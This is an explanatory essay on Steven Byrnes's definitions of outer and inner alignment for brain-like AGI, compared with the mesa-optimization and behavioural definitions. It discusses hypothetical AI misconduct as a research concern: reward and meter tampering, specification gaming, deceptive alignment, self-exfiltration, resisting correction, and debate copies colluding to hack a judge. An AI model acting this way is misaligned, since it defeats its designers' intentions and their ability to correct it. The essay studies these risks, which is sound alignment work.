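# Steven Byrnes's definitions of outer and inner alignment for brain-like AGI

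## What do outer and inner alignment mean in Byrnes's account?

Steven Byrnes is a physicist turned AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial intelligence that is as capable as people and societies of people and uses learning and planning methods similar to the brain's. Programmers would write a reward function, which is code that scores how well things are going, and over time the system would learn what tends to earn a good score. This can go wrong in two places, and Byrnes defines a kind of alignment for each. The system is *outer-aligned* if the reward function gives high scores when the system does what its designer wanted and low scores when it doesn't. It is *inner-aligned* if its learned estimate of how good a plan is agrees with the score the plan would actually earn.

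Byrnes defines both terms in *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of his series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", which he published in 2022 and last revised in January 2026. He took the terms from a 2019 paper, knowing that it used them for a different pair of layers.

### The parts of the agent

In the introduction to his *Valence series* (2023), Byrnes describes, roughly, a hungry person who thinks of walking to the shop to get candy, and goes. This example contains every element used in his definitions of outer and inner alignment.

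The *world-model* is the person's learned picture of the world and of what their actions would lead to. It includes, for example, that the shop is around the corner, that it sells candy, and that candy costs money. The *planner* proposes thoughts and plans, such as "I'll walk over and get some candy". The *value function* estimates how much reward a plan will bring, and the *reward function* supplies the actual reward when the hungry person eats. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with learning from reward, the value function is called the "critic" and the planner is roughly the "actor". Byrnes places the brain in the family called actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, which is named after these two parts and the world-model.

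The walk to the shop shows the difference between reward and value. Walking there isn't especially pleasant and the person gets no food on the way, but they keep going because the plan's estimated value is high. The world-model and the value function can also be wrong separately. The world-model needs correcting if the shop turns out to have closed down, while the value function needs correcting if the candy turns out to be disgusting.

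### Why Byrnes thinks the brain works this way

Byrnes says that when he calls the brain a model-based reinforcement learner, he means only that people predict what will happen, revise their predictions when surprised, use them to make decisions, and avoid repeating actions that hurt them. He denies that the brain runs any particular algorithm from the research literature.

Byrnes's claims about where the parts are in the brain are more specific and more open to challenge. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, the second post of the series, he proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, starts out producing useless signals and becomes useful only by learning within a lifetime. He compares it to an artificial neural network that starts from random settings. The genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale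 wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, so this part of the brain is not a blank slate.

The remaining tenth, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. In *Two subsystems*, the third post, Byrnes calls it the *Steering Subsystem* because it sends the signals that steer the learning. It contains many inborn rules, such as "when cold, get goosebumps" and "when undernourished, start rewarding food". In his account, the cortexes of squirrels and humans run broadly similar learning algorithms, and squirrels end up burying nuts while humans chase social status largely because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

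The genome can't contain a rule about candy shops, because nothing fixes in advance which neurons will come to represent a candy shop. Byrnes addresses this problem with *Thought Assessors*, which learn to predict from the current thought what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, including one for goosebumps and another for crying. The most important one is the value function.

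In a brain-like AGI, people would write the Steering Subsystem as ordinary source code, and they wouldn't have to copy the human one. Byrnes expects developers to include a curiosity drive, at least early in training, because learning would probably stall without it. He doesn't expect them to include anything like human social instincts unless someone works out how those instincts function and persuades developers to add them. A company could instead, for example, reward its system for raising the company's bank balance.

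Researchers dispute the learning-from-scratch claim. Byrnes lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among its likely opponents, since they hold that evolution gave the cortex specialized inborn abilities. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as an ally. Some of his evidence comes from newborns, whose movements seem to depend mainly on circuits below the cortex, and some from how alike the different areas of cortex look. But he says most of his confidence comes from how well the assumption has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is hard for an outsider to check.

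*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account by another researcher in *Asterisk*, describes the wider theory as "far from validated in its details", but cites a 2023 study in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolved, species-specific rules were concentrated in those regions, but the finding is also compatible with a cortex that has some inborn content. The two alignment definitions don't depend on this argument. They need a source of reward that people write and an estimate of reward that the system learns, and engineers could build that combination whatever the cortex turns out to do.

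### One decision, step by step

Slowed down, the trip for candy goes like this in Byrnes's model:

1. The planner settles on a thought: "I'll walk to the shop and get candy."
2. The Thought Assessors turn the thought into predictions. One might predict a sweet taste. The value function puts out a single number for how good the plan is.
3. The Steering Subsystem issues the working verdict, a signal that Byrnes calls *valence*. If it has evidence of its own, such as a sharp pain in the foot, it can overrule the value function. On an ordinary walk it has none, and it adopts the value function's number as it stands.
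4. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and the person starts walking. If it is negative, the thought drops out and the planner comes up with another one, perhaps "I'll make toast instead."
5. The person eats. Innate circuits register food in a hungry body, reward arrives, and the learning algorithm corrects the value function.

For the last step Byrnes has in mind something like *temporal difference learning*, a standard method that nudges each estimate toward what happened next. Leaving out any discount for delay, the textbook rule is

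$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r + V' - V)$$

where $V$ is the old estimate, $r$ the reward that has just arrived, $V'$ the estimate of what is still to come, and $\alpha$ a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the value function rated the candy plan at 5, eating brought a reward of 8, and nothing more was to follow. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the estimate moves from 5 to 5.3. Many such trips would bring it close to 8.

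The order of events matters more here than the arithmetic. The value function evaluated the plan at step 2, when there was no reward to use. The reward function could have influenced the choice to set out only through what the value function had learned from earlier trips.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, Byrnes argues that correcting the value function after a mistake is not always enough. It is enough when candy turns out to be disappointing, because the person has only wasted a walk and will know better next time. But an AGI might consider copying itself out of the laboratory or editing its own reward function. If its value function wrongly rates such a plan as good, the AGI carries it out, and the correction comes too late to help.

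### The two definitions and the chain between them

Byrnes gives each definition twice, once for readers who know reinforcement learning and once for readers who know neuroscience. In close paraphrase:

| | In reinforcement learning terms | In neuroscience terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Outer alignment** | The ground-truth reward function produces rewards that agree with what the designers want. | The innate drives fire in a way that tracks how well the AGI is carrying out the designer's intentions. |
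| **Inner alignment** | The learned value function's estimate for a plan agrees with the reward the plan eventually brings. | An imagined plan, put together from concepts in the world-model, has a valence that accurately reflects the innate drives it would set off. |

"Ground truth" here means the signal that the learning algorithm treats as correct, even if that signal poorly reflects what anyone wanted.

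The wording of these sentences has hardly changed since the original version of the post, *The alignment problem*. The main change is that Byrnes replaced "value function" with "learned value function". Later in the post, he defines inner alignment more broadly, as agreement between the Steering Subsystem's code and all the Thought Assessors, but the value function is the case he cares about. He also mostly assumes that reward depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world.

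The designer writes a reward function to capture their intentions. The reward function trains a value function, which determines which plans the system keeps. Suppose a designer wants an AGI to invent a better solar cell (the goal is one of Byrnes's stock examples, but the details here are made up) and rewards high efficiency readings from a test bench. The planner generates two plans, one to improve the cell's coating and one to tamper with the meter. If the reward function would reward tampering, the system is outer-misaligned, because the code rewards something the designer never wanted. If the designer foresaw this and wrote a reliable penalty for tampering, the system could still be inner-misaligned. Its value function might rate the tampering plan highly because it was trained to value high readings and its training never included a tampered meter.

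Byrnes's real-life example of outer misalignment is the video game *Coast Runners*. Programmers wanted an AI-driven boat to follow the race course, but the reward was the game score, and the boat piled up points by going in circles, on fire. Other researchers call this "specification gaming", which Byrnes treats as a near-synonym for outer misalignment. He likewise treats "goal misgeneralization" as a near-synonym for inner misalignment.

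If both matches hold, the value function's estimates follow the rewards and the rewards follow the programmer's intentions, so the AGI will adopt a plan if and only if the plan fits those intentions. Byrnes calls this *intent alignment*, meaning that the AGI is trying to do what the programmer meant it to try to do. It can still make mistakes in the attempt. An AGI could in principle also be intent-aligned without either match, if its value function strayed from a bad reward function and happened to land on what the programmer wanted, but nobody would want to rely on that.

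Byrnes deliberately leaves open what the designer ought to want. Other researchers define "alignment" by a particular aim. Some say an aligned AGI tries, at any given moment, to do what its human supervisor wants it to be trying to do, while others say it shares the supervisor's values or the collective values of humanity. Byrnes thinks the choice among such aims is still open, and he wants the word to cover more modest projects too. For example, he would call an AGI aligned if it only wanted to design a solar cell, with no inclination to take over anything along the way, as long as its designers had set out to build that. It would still count as aligned even though it shared nobody's values in particular.

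Byrnes acknowledges that, because this definition is neutral about whether the designers' intentions are good, maniacs who built an AGI to kill everyone, and succeeded, would have an aligned AGI. He also concedes in a footnote that a designer's intentions may be vague or even incoherent, which leaves the reward function nothing definite to match. He calls that a serious issue but mostly leaves it aside.

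### The addictive drug

Byrnes thinks the clearest examples of inner misalignment come from people. Many people who could try a highly addictive drug refuse because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function, meaning their innate drives, would score the drug very highly if they took it, but their value function, which evaluates plans, rates taking it as bad. They therefore never take the drug and never receive the reward that would correct the value function's low estimate.

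A person with alcoholism may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects. Byrnes describes this as people in effect editing their own reward function to match their value function, whereas training is supposed to change the value function to match the reward function.

Staying off heroin counts as inner misalignment even though it is good for the person, because inner alignment is a relation between two parts of an agent. The person in the example is the agent, and an agent's own plans generally look right to it. Byrnes remarks that this is also true of Skynet and HAL 9000. The mismatch is a problem for someone who wrote the reward function and was counting on it to determine what the agent would pursue. *Reward Function Design*, a later glossary of his ideas, repeats the example unchanged, with a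 warning that other writers define these terms in conflicting ways.

Whether the example is clean depends on how far ahead one counts the reward. Addiction costs people their health and their friends, and innate drives penalize those losses too. If a life with the drug would bring less total reward than a life without it, then the value function was right about the eventual reward, and there was no mismatch. Byrnes's reading holds only if the drug is so rewarding that taking it would bring more total reward despite those losses, or if one stops counting soon after the dose. The medicines pose a problem for a programmer either way, because an agent that can foresee what a reward will do to it can act to change the reward. The programmer then has a hard time working out from the reward function what the agent will end up trying to do.

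## How does this differ from the mesa-optimization meaning?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for a situation in which nobody writes the agent's planning algorithm. The programmers ask only for good performance on a task, but the training process produces a model with its own goals.

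### The 2019 definitions

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the cap itself doesn't search for anything, even though its designer did.

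Training a neural network is also a search, in which the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve some score. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the *base optimizer* and its score the *base objective*. An image classifier generally does no searching of its own, but if planning helps with a task, the base optimizer might find a network that runs a planning algorithm. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and call the goal it plans toward its *mesa-objective*.

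Outer alignment then means closing the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The first is called "outer" because its gap is between the system and the people outside it, and the second is called "inner" because its gap is entirely inside the system.

Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever produced good scores in training. Suppose an agent learns to get through mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives it 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that gave 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores, so you can't tell from the training results which one the agent learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may walk competently to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent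 that does this *pseudo-aligned*, and one that would head for a blue door *robustly aligned*.

This problem only arises if training has produced a mesa-optimizer, so one possible solution is to prevent that. After training, the base objective no longer influences what the model does. Both points change in the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.

### Steered optimizers

In July 2020 Byrnes asked other researchers to keep a second scenario in mind, which he called the *steered optimizer*. In this scenario, programmers write the inner algorithm themselves. The algorithm learns about the world, plans, acts, and keeps running without a reset. While it runs, a reward calculator sends it signals that shape its goals.

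The programmers can't write a goal such as "make paperclips" into the planner, because the system has no concept of a paperclip when it starts. The genome can't contain a rule about candy shops for the same reason. The programmers have to let the system run, and reward it once it has formed the concept.

| | Mesa-optimizer | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the inner algorithm?** | Nobody. The training process finds it. | Programmers. |
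| **Does it have goals by design?** | No. It may have none, and if it has any, the programmers don't know what they are. | Yes. It forms goals from reward signals, but the programmers don't know which goals it has at a given moment. |
| **How many training episodes?** | Probably millions. | As few as one, or several with debugging in between. |
| **When is it hard to read?** | From the start. | More and more, as its world-model grows. |
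| **What does inner alignment compare?** | The base objective and the mesa-objective. | The reward function and the goals learned from it. |

Someone worried about a mesa-optimizer first has to find out whether the model has an objective at all. The programmers of a steered optimizer know that it has goals and which part of the code holds the value function, but they still know little about what value that function assigns to a recently learned concept.

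The opportunities for correction also differ. A mesa-optimizer leaves training with whatever objective it has, and a mismatch with the base objective may show only when its environment changes. A steered optimizer keeps receiving rewards, so its programmers can keep correcting it, but it can also anticipate a correction and avoid it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a related danger during training, *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end.

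### Two readings of the human case

Human beings can illustrate either meaning, which is one reason people confuse them.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy for mesa-optimization. To a first approximation, natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes, so evolution is the base optimizer and genetic fitness is the base objective. The brain is the mesa-optimizer. It is inner misaligned because people care about many things, but few care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide not to have children. Outer alignment has no natural counterpart here because evolution has no intentions. In the AI version, it would be the match between what the programmers want and the score they use to select models. Hubinger and colleagues say the analogy would not survive close scrutiny, and they use it only to explain the concepts.

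Byrnes prefers an analogy based on learning within a single lifetime. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) compares the human genome to the code that programmers write to train and run an agent that plays Pac-Man. The programmers take the role of evolution, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training the agent, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained agent's play. In this analogy, inner alignment is the match between a person's value function and their innate drives. Outer alignment again needs a designer, so in 2020 Byrnes imagined an alien who wants people to take a certain drug and builds their brains to crave it after the first dose. The reward function does what the alien intended, so outer alignment holds. But a person who understands how it works can refuse the first dose, and then inner alignment fails.

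The same behavior can count as inner misalignment under one definition but not the other. A couple who decide not to have children, and are as happy as they expected to be, are a standard example of inner misalignment by the 2019 definition. By Byrnes's definition they are not, because their value functions predicted the rewards correctly. Their innate drives still diverge from genetic fitness, but that would be *outer* misalignment if evolution were treated as the designer. Conversely, refusing heroin may be inner misalignment by Byrnes's definition, but it probably doesn't harm a person's genetic fitness.

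Byrnes concedes that a brain fits both descriptions, since evolution searched for the whole brain and the brain's own reward circuits steer its learning. He disagrees about how people will build AGI. He defines the evolution analogy as having three parts: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is the AGI on its own and doesn't need the outer one while it thinks. He finds any two of these plausible together but doubts that all three will hold.

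Byrnes has several reasons to expect people to write AGI's learning algorithm themselves rather than find it through automated search. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied wings and aerodynamics instead of breeding machines over many generations. People also wrote the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He thinks this is because automated search works best for algorithms that need little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as an image classifier. Learning algorithms tend to need a lot of computation but rest on a few general principles. If each candidate needed months to build up its knowledge of the world, an automated search could test very few of them. And an algorithm that emerged inside a neural network might have to do everything by multiplying matrices, even sorting a list, which would make it much slower than ordinary code.

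These arguments are about which kind of AGI is more likely, and Byrnes says he doesn't know which would be easier to make safe. He acknowledges that the weakest point in his case is that training might produce a model that already knows a great deal and can keep learning by itself, as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could to a limited degree.

Byrnes still uses the old terms. In *The technical alignment problem*, he says the two usages "have a ton in common" and are more alike than different. That is fair with respect to their structure. In both, people write something that scores behavior, the system acts on something it has learned, and the score affects behavior only through learning. But because he kept the terms, a sentence such as "this system is inner-aligned" is ambiguous unless the reader knows whose definition is in use.

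### A third meaning, based on behavior

Some researchers apply the words without looking inside the system. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) offers several framings, and the first of them works by a simple test. Train an agent until it earns high reward, move it to a new environment without further training, and watch what it does:

- If it behaves incompetently, its capabilities have failed to carry over.
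- If it behaves competently and does what people want, it is aligned.
- If it competently does something undesirable that the original reward function would score highly, that is an outer alignment failure.
- If it competently does something undesirable that the original reward function would score low, that is an inner alignment failure.

The agent that walks to a red object instead of a blue door belongs in the last group, whether or not it contains a mesa-optimizer. Ngo puts tampering with the reward signal in its own category, because the tampered signal may be high when the original function would have given a low score.

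The test requires someone to apply the old reward function in the new environment. This is easy if an agent trained to play the board game Go against a computer now plays a person. It is much harder if an agent moves from a simulation to the real world, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function. Ngo therefore also asks what caused the misbehavior. He counts it as mainly an outer failure if different training rewards would easily have prevented it, and as mainly an inner failure if the agent had a strong tendency to generalize badly whatever the rewards. In a further version, he asks the same question about the goals represented inside the agent.

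Ngo's last framing comes closest to describing Byrnes's agent because it covers systems that keep learning after release. If such a system causes harm but better feedback would have quickly changed its goals, Ngo calls this an "online" outer failure. If feedback barely changes its goals, the cause must be either the rewards it received earlier, when its goals were easier to change, or its tendency to generalize badly. Byrnes would classify the same failure by comparing the value function with the reward function, whereas Ngo's classification depends on how easily someone could have corrected the system.

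Byrnes added a note to *The technical alignment problem* in April 2025 that gives "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization" as near-synonyms for outer and inner misalignment. Ngo also uses "goal misgeneralization" for his behavioral kind of inner failure. Each pair of terms matches in typical cases. For example, the boat that circled for points was gaming its specification, and its reward function was outer-misaligned in Byrnes's sense.

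But specification gaming is something a system does, whereas Byrnes's outer misalignment is a fault in the reward function. A reward function that would reward tampering with a meter is faulty even if the agent never thinks of tampering. The terms in the other pair also differ, because a value function can be wrong about a plan that the agent never carries out, which leaves no behavior to classify. Ngo also requires the behavior to be undesirable, because he finds it strange to call an agent inner-misaligned when it is doing what people want. Byrnes accepts that result, and his main example is the person who stays off heroin. The near-synonyms are good enough for finding related research, but they can't replace his definitions.

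### Could a mesa-optimizer grow inside a steered optimizer?

The contrast between the two scenarios assumes that programmers know which part of a steered optimizer does the planning. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, questioned this in a discussion with Byrnes. He argued that a large enough model trained on enough variety will learn how to learn, whether or not anyone wrote a learning algorithm for it to use after training. Many people had become convinced of this because of GPT-3, and Demski had come to think it practically inevitable for most tasks. He suggested that Byrnes was dismissing learned learning algorithms for the same reasons he dismissed mesa-optimizers.

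Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) explains why he thinks harmful mesa-optimizers are hard to exclude. A rich space of possible models contains some of them. A powerful search keeps only the models with very high scores, and some harmful mesa-optimizers will score very well, so there is a chance that the search will return one. Favoring simpler models may not exclude them either. A mesa-optimizer needs goals and a planning method on top of its knowledge of the world, but a model that predicts a world full of people already has to represent goals and plans, and a mesa-optimizer could reuse that machinery with little added complexity.

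Byrnes replied in the comments that he hoped to avoid the problem by not searching through such a broad space. In the AGI he imagines, people write the *inference algorithm*, the procedure that works out what follows from what the system knows. Training still has to find a world-model, but he thought this kind of world-model would leave less room for the problem to arise than a neural network with a hundred layers, though he hadn't thought about it very hard. Demski found this much more interesting than what he had thought Byrnes was proposing. It is a reasonable answer if someone can write that algorithm, but it doesn't protect a developer who builds the world-model out of a large general-purpose network.

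A commenter on Byrnes's work raised a different possibility, in which no separate agent has to appear by chance. The planner sometimes generates the thought "what are my goals here?" and finds better plans as a result, so the value function learns to rate that thought highly. The planner then starts to predict how well each plan would serve its stated goals, and these predictions turn out to be more reliable than the value function's own estimates. The value function gradually learns to rate highly whatever the planner recommends. The goals that determine which plans are chosen are then beliefs stored in the world-model, and they may not match what the value function originally rated highly.

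Byrnes answered that the value function treats thoughts about oneself like any other thoughts. In his model, the function works roughly by looking up each concept in a thought in a long table of positive and negative scores, then adding up the scores. "My goals" is one of those concepts, and it can motivate the agent only if it has some connection to past reward. If Byrnes simply declared that his goal was to maximize the share of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, the idea would not motivate him.

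He also pointed out that the value function never stops learning. For example, a woman who has always loved jazz puts some on while she is depressed and gets no pleasure from it. She turns it off and learns not to bother when she is in that mood. Similarly, a goal that stopped leading to reward would lose its appeal. The commenter accepted part of this, but still thought that the planner would rely mostly on its own estimates in very long projects.

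The jazz example works because the disappointment comes within minutes. But Byrnes has also described a hermit who spends years writing a book and coming up with clever turns of phrase, with no outside reward to confirm that they are any good. An AGI carrying out a plan that takes years could be in the same position. His reply is therefore a stronger argument against arbitrary goals, such as the one about shirt buttons, than against goals that predicted reward well at first and then drifted.

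### Do the definitions fit language models?

The 2019 definitions can apply to a large language model. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, is the base optimizer, and it is unclear whether the resulting model does any search of its own. Ngo's behavioral test can also be adapted, although he considers it an open question how much inner misalignment will occur outside reinforcement learning.

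Byrnes's version of inner alignment needs a learned value function that the system consults before it acts. The first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, involves neither a reward function nor a value function. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. One common method, proximal policy optimization, trains a critic to estimate how much reward a partly written answer will earn. The training algorithm uses this estimate to adjust the model's weights according to whether an answer did better or worse than expected. Developers ordinarily don't run the critic once the model is in use. Another method, group relative policy optimization, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

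With either method, the finished model writes its answer without a critic to approve or reject its plans, so Byrnes's definition of inner alignment doesn't apply. His definition of outer alignment still does, because the rewards in training may or may not have matched what the developers wanted. A developer could also keep a critic and use it to choose among several draft answers, which would bring the system closer to his model. A language model might also form estimates of value in its weights, though Ngo noted in 2022 that nobody knew whether GPT-3 did this. If a model used such estimates to search for plans, the 2019 definitions would apply to it.

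Byrnes doesn't claim that his account covers language models. In his January 2026 revision of *The technical alignment problem*, he calls them a profoundly different class of algorithm. He says their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating what people have written, which may help them follow instructions sensibly. He thinks this reliance on imitation also limits them, because they can't figure out things people don't already know the way human societies can.

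If a language model proved a long-open mathematical conjecture, that would count against this claim, because the model couldn't have copied a proof that nobody had. Byrnes could answer that people had posed the problem and built the field around it, and that he was comparing language models with whole societies, which developed mathematics from nothing. But that would put a much weaker limit on language models than his words suggest. Or he could credit the result to reinforcement learning, but then imitation would explain less of what these models can do than he says. His definitions don't depend on what language models can do, because they describe agents with a reward function and a learned critic.

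## What would count as a match, and why might it fail?

Byrnes's definition of inner alignment requires the value function to agree with the reward function, so he has to specify what counts as agreement. His first attempt, in *My AGI Threat Model* (March 2021), was slightly wrong. It described the inner alignment problem as the danger that the two functions might differ. Abram Demski replied in the comments that they *should* differ, because a reward function scores a single moment and a value function estimates the rewards still to come.

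### The equation for a correct value function

Demski pointed out that reinforcement learning already has a precise notion of a match. A value function is correct for a given reward function and world-model if it solves the *Bellman equation*, which in one common form is

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Here $s$ is the agent's present situation, $V(s)$ is the value of that situation, and $r(s)$ is the reward the agent gets there. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability, according to the world-model, that action $a$ leads from $s$ to a next situation $s'$. The sum is the average value of what follows an action, and "max" takes the highest average among the available actions. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A situation's value is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what follows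 the best action.

Demski's example was an agent that gets reward for being high up and is standing at the top of a slide. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. The top of the slide gives a reward of 10 once, and then the agent is at the bottom and gets 0 from then on, so the top is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. A nearby ledge gives a reward of only 3, but gives it at every step for as long as the agent stays. Its value satisfies $V = 3 + 0.9V$, so $V = 30$. The reward function is higher for the slide, but the correct value function is three times as high for the ledge. An agent whose value function copied the reward function would choose the slide and get less total discounted reward.

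Byrnes said he had been picturing an agent that imagines a plan through to its end. For example, someone puts on their shoes because they can picture themselves eating candy ten minutes later, and the value function seems to be predicting what the reward function will do at that moment. Demski answered that the two outputs would still differ, because the reward function gives a score for each moment of the trip, while the value function gives one number for the whole plan. That number should include the slump after the candy, even though the imagined plan stops before it. Byrnes agreed that he had been careless, and the post now says that the value function might differ from the "(sum of the) reward function".

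The equation can still be read in two ways, because Demski allowed using the real world in place of the agent's world-model. Suppose the ledge is about to collapse and the agent doesn't know it. A value of 30 is then correct by the agent's world-model but wrong in reality. Byrnes's current definition compares the estimate with the reward a plan eventually brings, which seems to require the stricter, real-world reading.

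A harder problem is that the two functions take different inputs. The reward function takes whatever the programmers connect to it, such as a camera feed or the state of a button. The value function scores concepts in the world-model. You can't like football before you have the concept, even if you would enjoy it. You can also dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, though no innate drive detects infinite universes. Demski later suggested treating Byrnes's value function as expected utility in the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns a value to any event, not only to complete situations. The value of "the universe is infinite" would then be the average value of the situations in which it is true, weighted by their probability. This gives abstract thoughts a correct value in principle, but it doesn't supply rewards from which an agent could learn that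 value.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A learned value function will contain errors, so Demski added the condition that its predictions be *reliably* good, meaning never catastrophically wrong, or only with very low probability.

Suppose a planner is considering 1,000 plans. 999 of them are worth between 0 and 10, and the value function rates each of these exactly right. The last plan is worth −1,000, but the value function rates it 11. The error on that plan is 1,011, so the average error is only about 1. An agent that picked plans at random would choose the disastrous plan about once in a thousand tries, while an agent that takes the top-rated plan would choose it every time.

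Greater competence doesn't correct biased plan-scoring, and it may make a planning agent's behavior worse. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an agent with biased plan-scoring can pursue the wrong goal more competently when its world-model improves. A better planner might also search longer and find a bad plan that a worse planner would have missed.

Byrnes responded by loosening the accuracy requirement for ordinary plans but requiring the value function to give every catastrophic plan a negative rating. Developers could then program the AGI to do nothing whenever it rates every available action below zero. This would prevent catastrophic plans even if the value function were quite wrong about ordinary ones, as long as the AGI didn't want to tamper with the arrangement. In the example, lowering the disaster's rating from 11 to −1 would be enough,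 although the rating would still be off by 999. But this requires a detector that never misses a catastrophic plan, and Byrnes didn't claim to know how to build one.

### Why Byrnes expects inner misalignment

The simplest reason a match might fail is that many value functions fit the same history of rewards, just as two different objectives fit the mazes with red doors. Temporal difference learning changes an estimate only when the estimate differs from what happened, so it can't distinguish between these functions. For example, an aversion to lying and an aversion to getting caught can both fit the same rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity."

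An AGI's value function has to score a new idea by how the idea's parts resemble older thoughts. Byrnes remarks in *The technical alignment problem* that coming up with new ideas is the essence of intelligence, so the value function is least reliable when scoring the ideas that make a powerful system most useful.

Training can produce an agent with the wrong goal even if some training situations distinguish that goal from the intended one. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 in each training maze, and only 1 percent of the mazes distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may stop at that agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result.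 The proof shows only that such a failure is possible, and how likely it is depends on which goals a learning algorithm tends to learn first.

Credit assignment can also go wrong. After an unexpected reward, the learning algorithm uses the world-model to identify the cause, then raises the value of the concept for that cause. If the world-model has the wrong cause, the wrong concept gains value. Byrnes's example is the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was falling in love, when she was actually coming down with the flu. Credit can go only to concepts the agent already has, so if programmers reward honesty before the AGI has a concept of it, something else will gain the value.

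Even a well-placed value can shift when the world-model changes. Suppose an AGI values doing what its programmer wants, and at first thinks of the programmer as a single rational agent with consistent wishes. Later it learns that the programmer's wishes contradict each other, depend on context, and come from a brain made of neurons. The goal may still be "do what the programmer wants", but it is no longer clear what that refers to. Byrnes calls this an *ontological crisis*, and he stresses that nobody knows when one will happen. An AGI might be scrupulously helpful for seven years, then read a philosophy book that convinces it that everything is conscious, and stop valuing human lives more than rocks.

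Finally, the agent may protect its present goals from correction. In his exchange with Demski, Byrnes compared the reward function to an outsider who occasionally changes what the agent wants. An agent that understands this has a reason to prevent those changes, since it will achieve less of what it wants now if it later wants something else. People do this in a small way when they leave their phone across the room to avoid the temptation to look at it.

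A person with conflicting desires can act to stop one of them from winning. Someone who wants both to eat candy and to be healthy, for example, can throw all the candy away when they aren't hungry. Byrnes thinks a reward function will usually lead an AGI to have several conflicting desires, and that one of them might suppress the rest. A designer who wanted a balance between several motives could end up with an AGI that has only one, and might not be able to predict which.

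The obvious remedy is to make the AGI *corrigible*, meaning that it wants people to remain able to correct it. But its value function starts out random, so it can't be corrigible at first. Byrnes hopes that an AGI will be too incompetent to interfere with its training early on, and will have learned not to want to interfere by the time it can. He calls this transition terrifying. He doesn't think it is realistic to make interference impossible for a highly intelligent AGI.

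These mechanisms explain how a mismatch could arise, but not how likely one is. The last is the most worrying because it would stop further rewards from correcting any mismatch caused by the others.

### Why Byrnes expects outer misalignment

The reward function has to be code, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to turn an idea like "act ethically" into code. Researchers therefore look for substitutes they can score.

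One proposal, *AI safety via debate*, has two copies of an AGI argue for opposite answers to a question and rewards the winner. Programmers can easily write a reward for winning, but nobody knows how to write one for giving the right answer when the programmers don't know what it is. Proponents hope that the debater with the correct answer will usually win, and that the two copies will keep each other in check. Byrnes doubts that the copies will restrain each other, because one might hack the other, or both might cooperate to hack the judge. People could also supply rewards directly, but their time is expensive, and they can't always tell whether an AGI did the right thing, let alone whether it did it for the right reason.

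His other reason is that developers will reward some things only because they make the system more capable. His main example is curiosity. A sufficiently curious AGI might cover the Earth with computers to calculate more digits of π. Byrnes thinks developers could turn the curiosity reward off once the AGI is intelligent enough, but they might have to find the right moment by trial and error, with an AGI that might be trying to deceive them.

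Developers also reward intermediate steps, because an agent learns faster if it doesn't have to wait for the final result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example of how badly this can go. An agent starts in a waiting area where the reward is 0, passes through a gateway where the reward is -1 per step, and reaches a goal with a large reward. It then returns to the waiting area, which usually takes a long time to leave.

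Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and leaving the waiting area takes 100 steps on average. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do. To encourage progress, the programmer changes the reward for each step in the gateway from −1 to 1. A circuit now earns about 0.21 per step, but standing in the gateway forever earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays in the gateway, where it gets −1 per step under the original reward function, the worst possible result.

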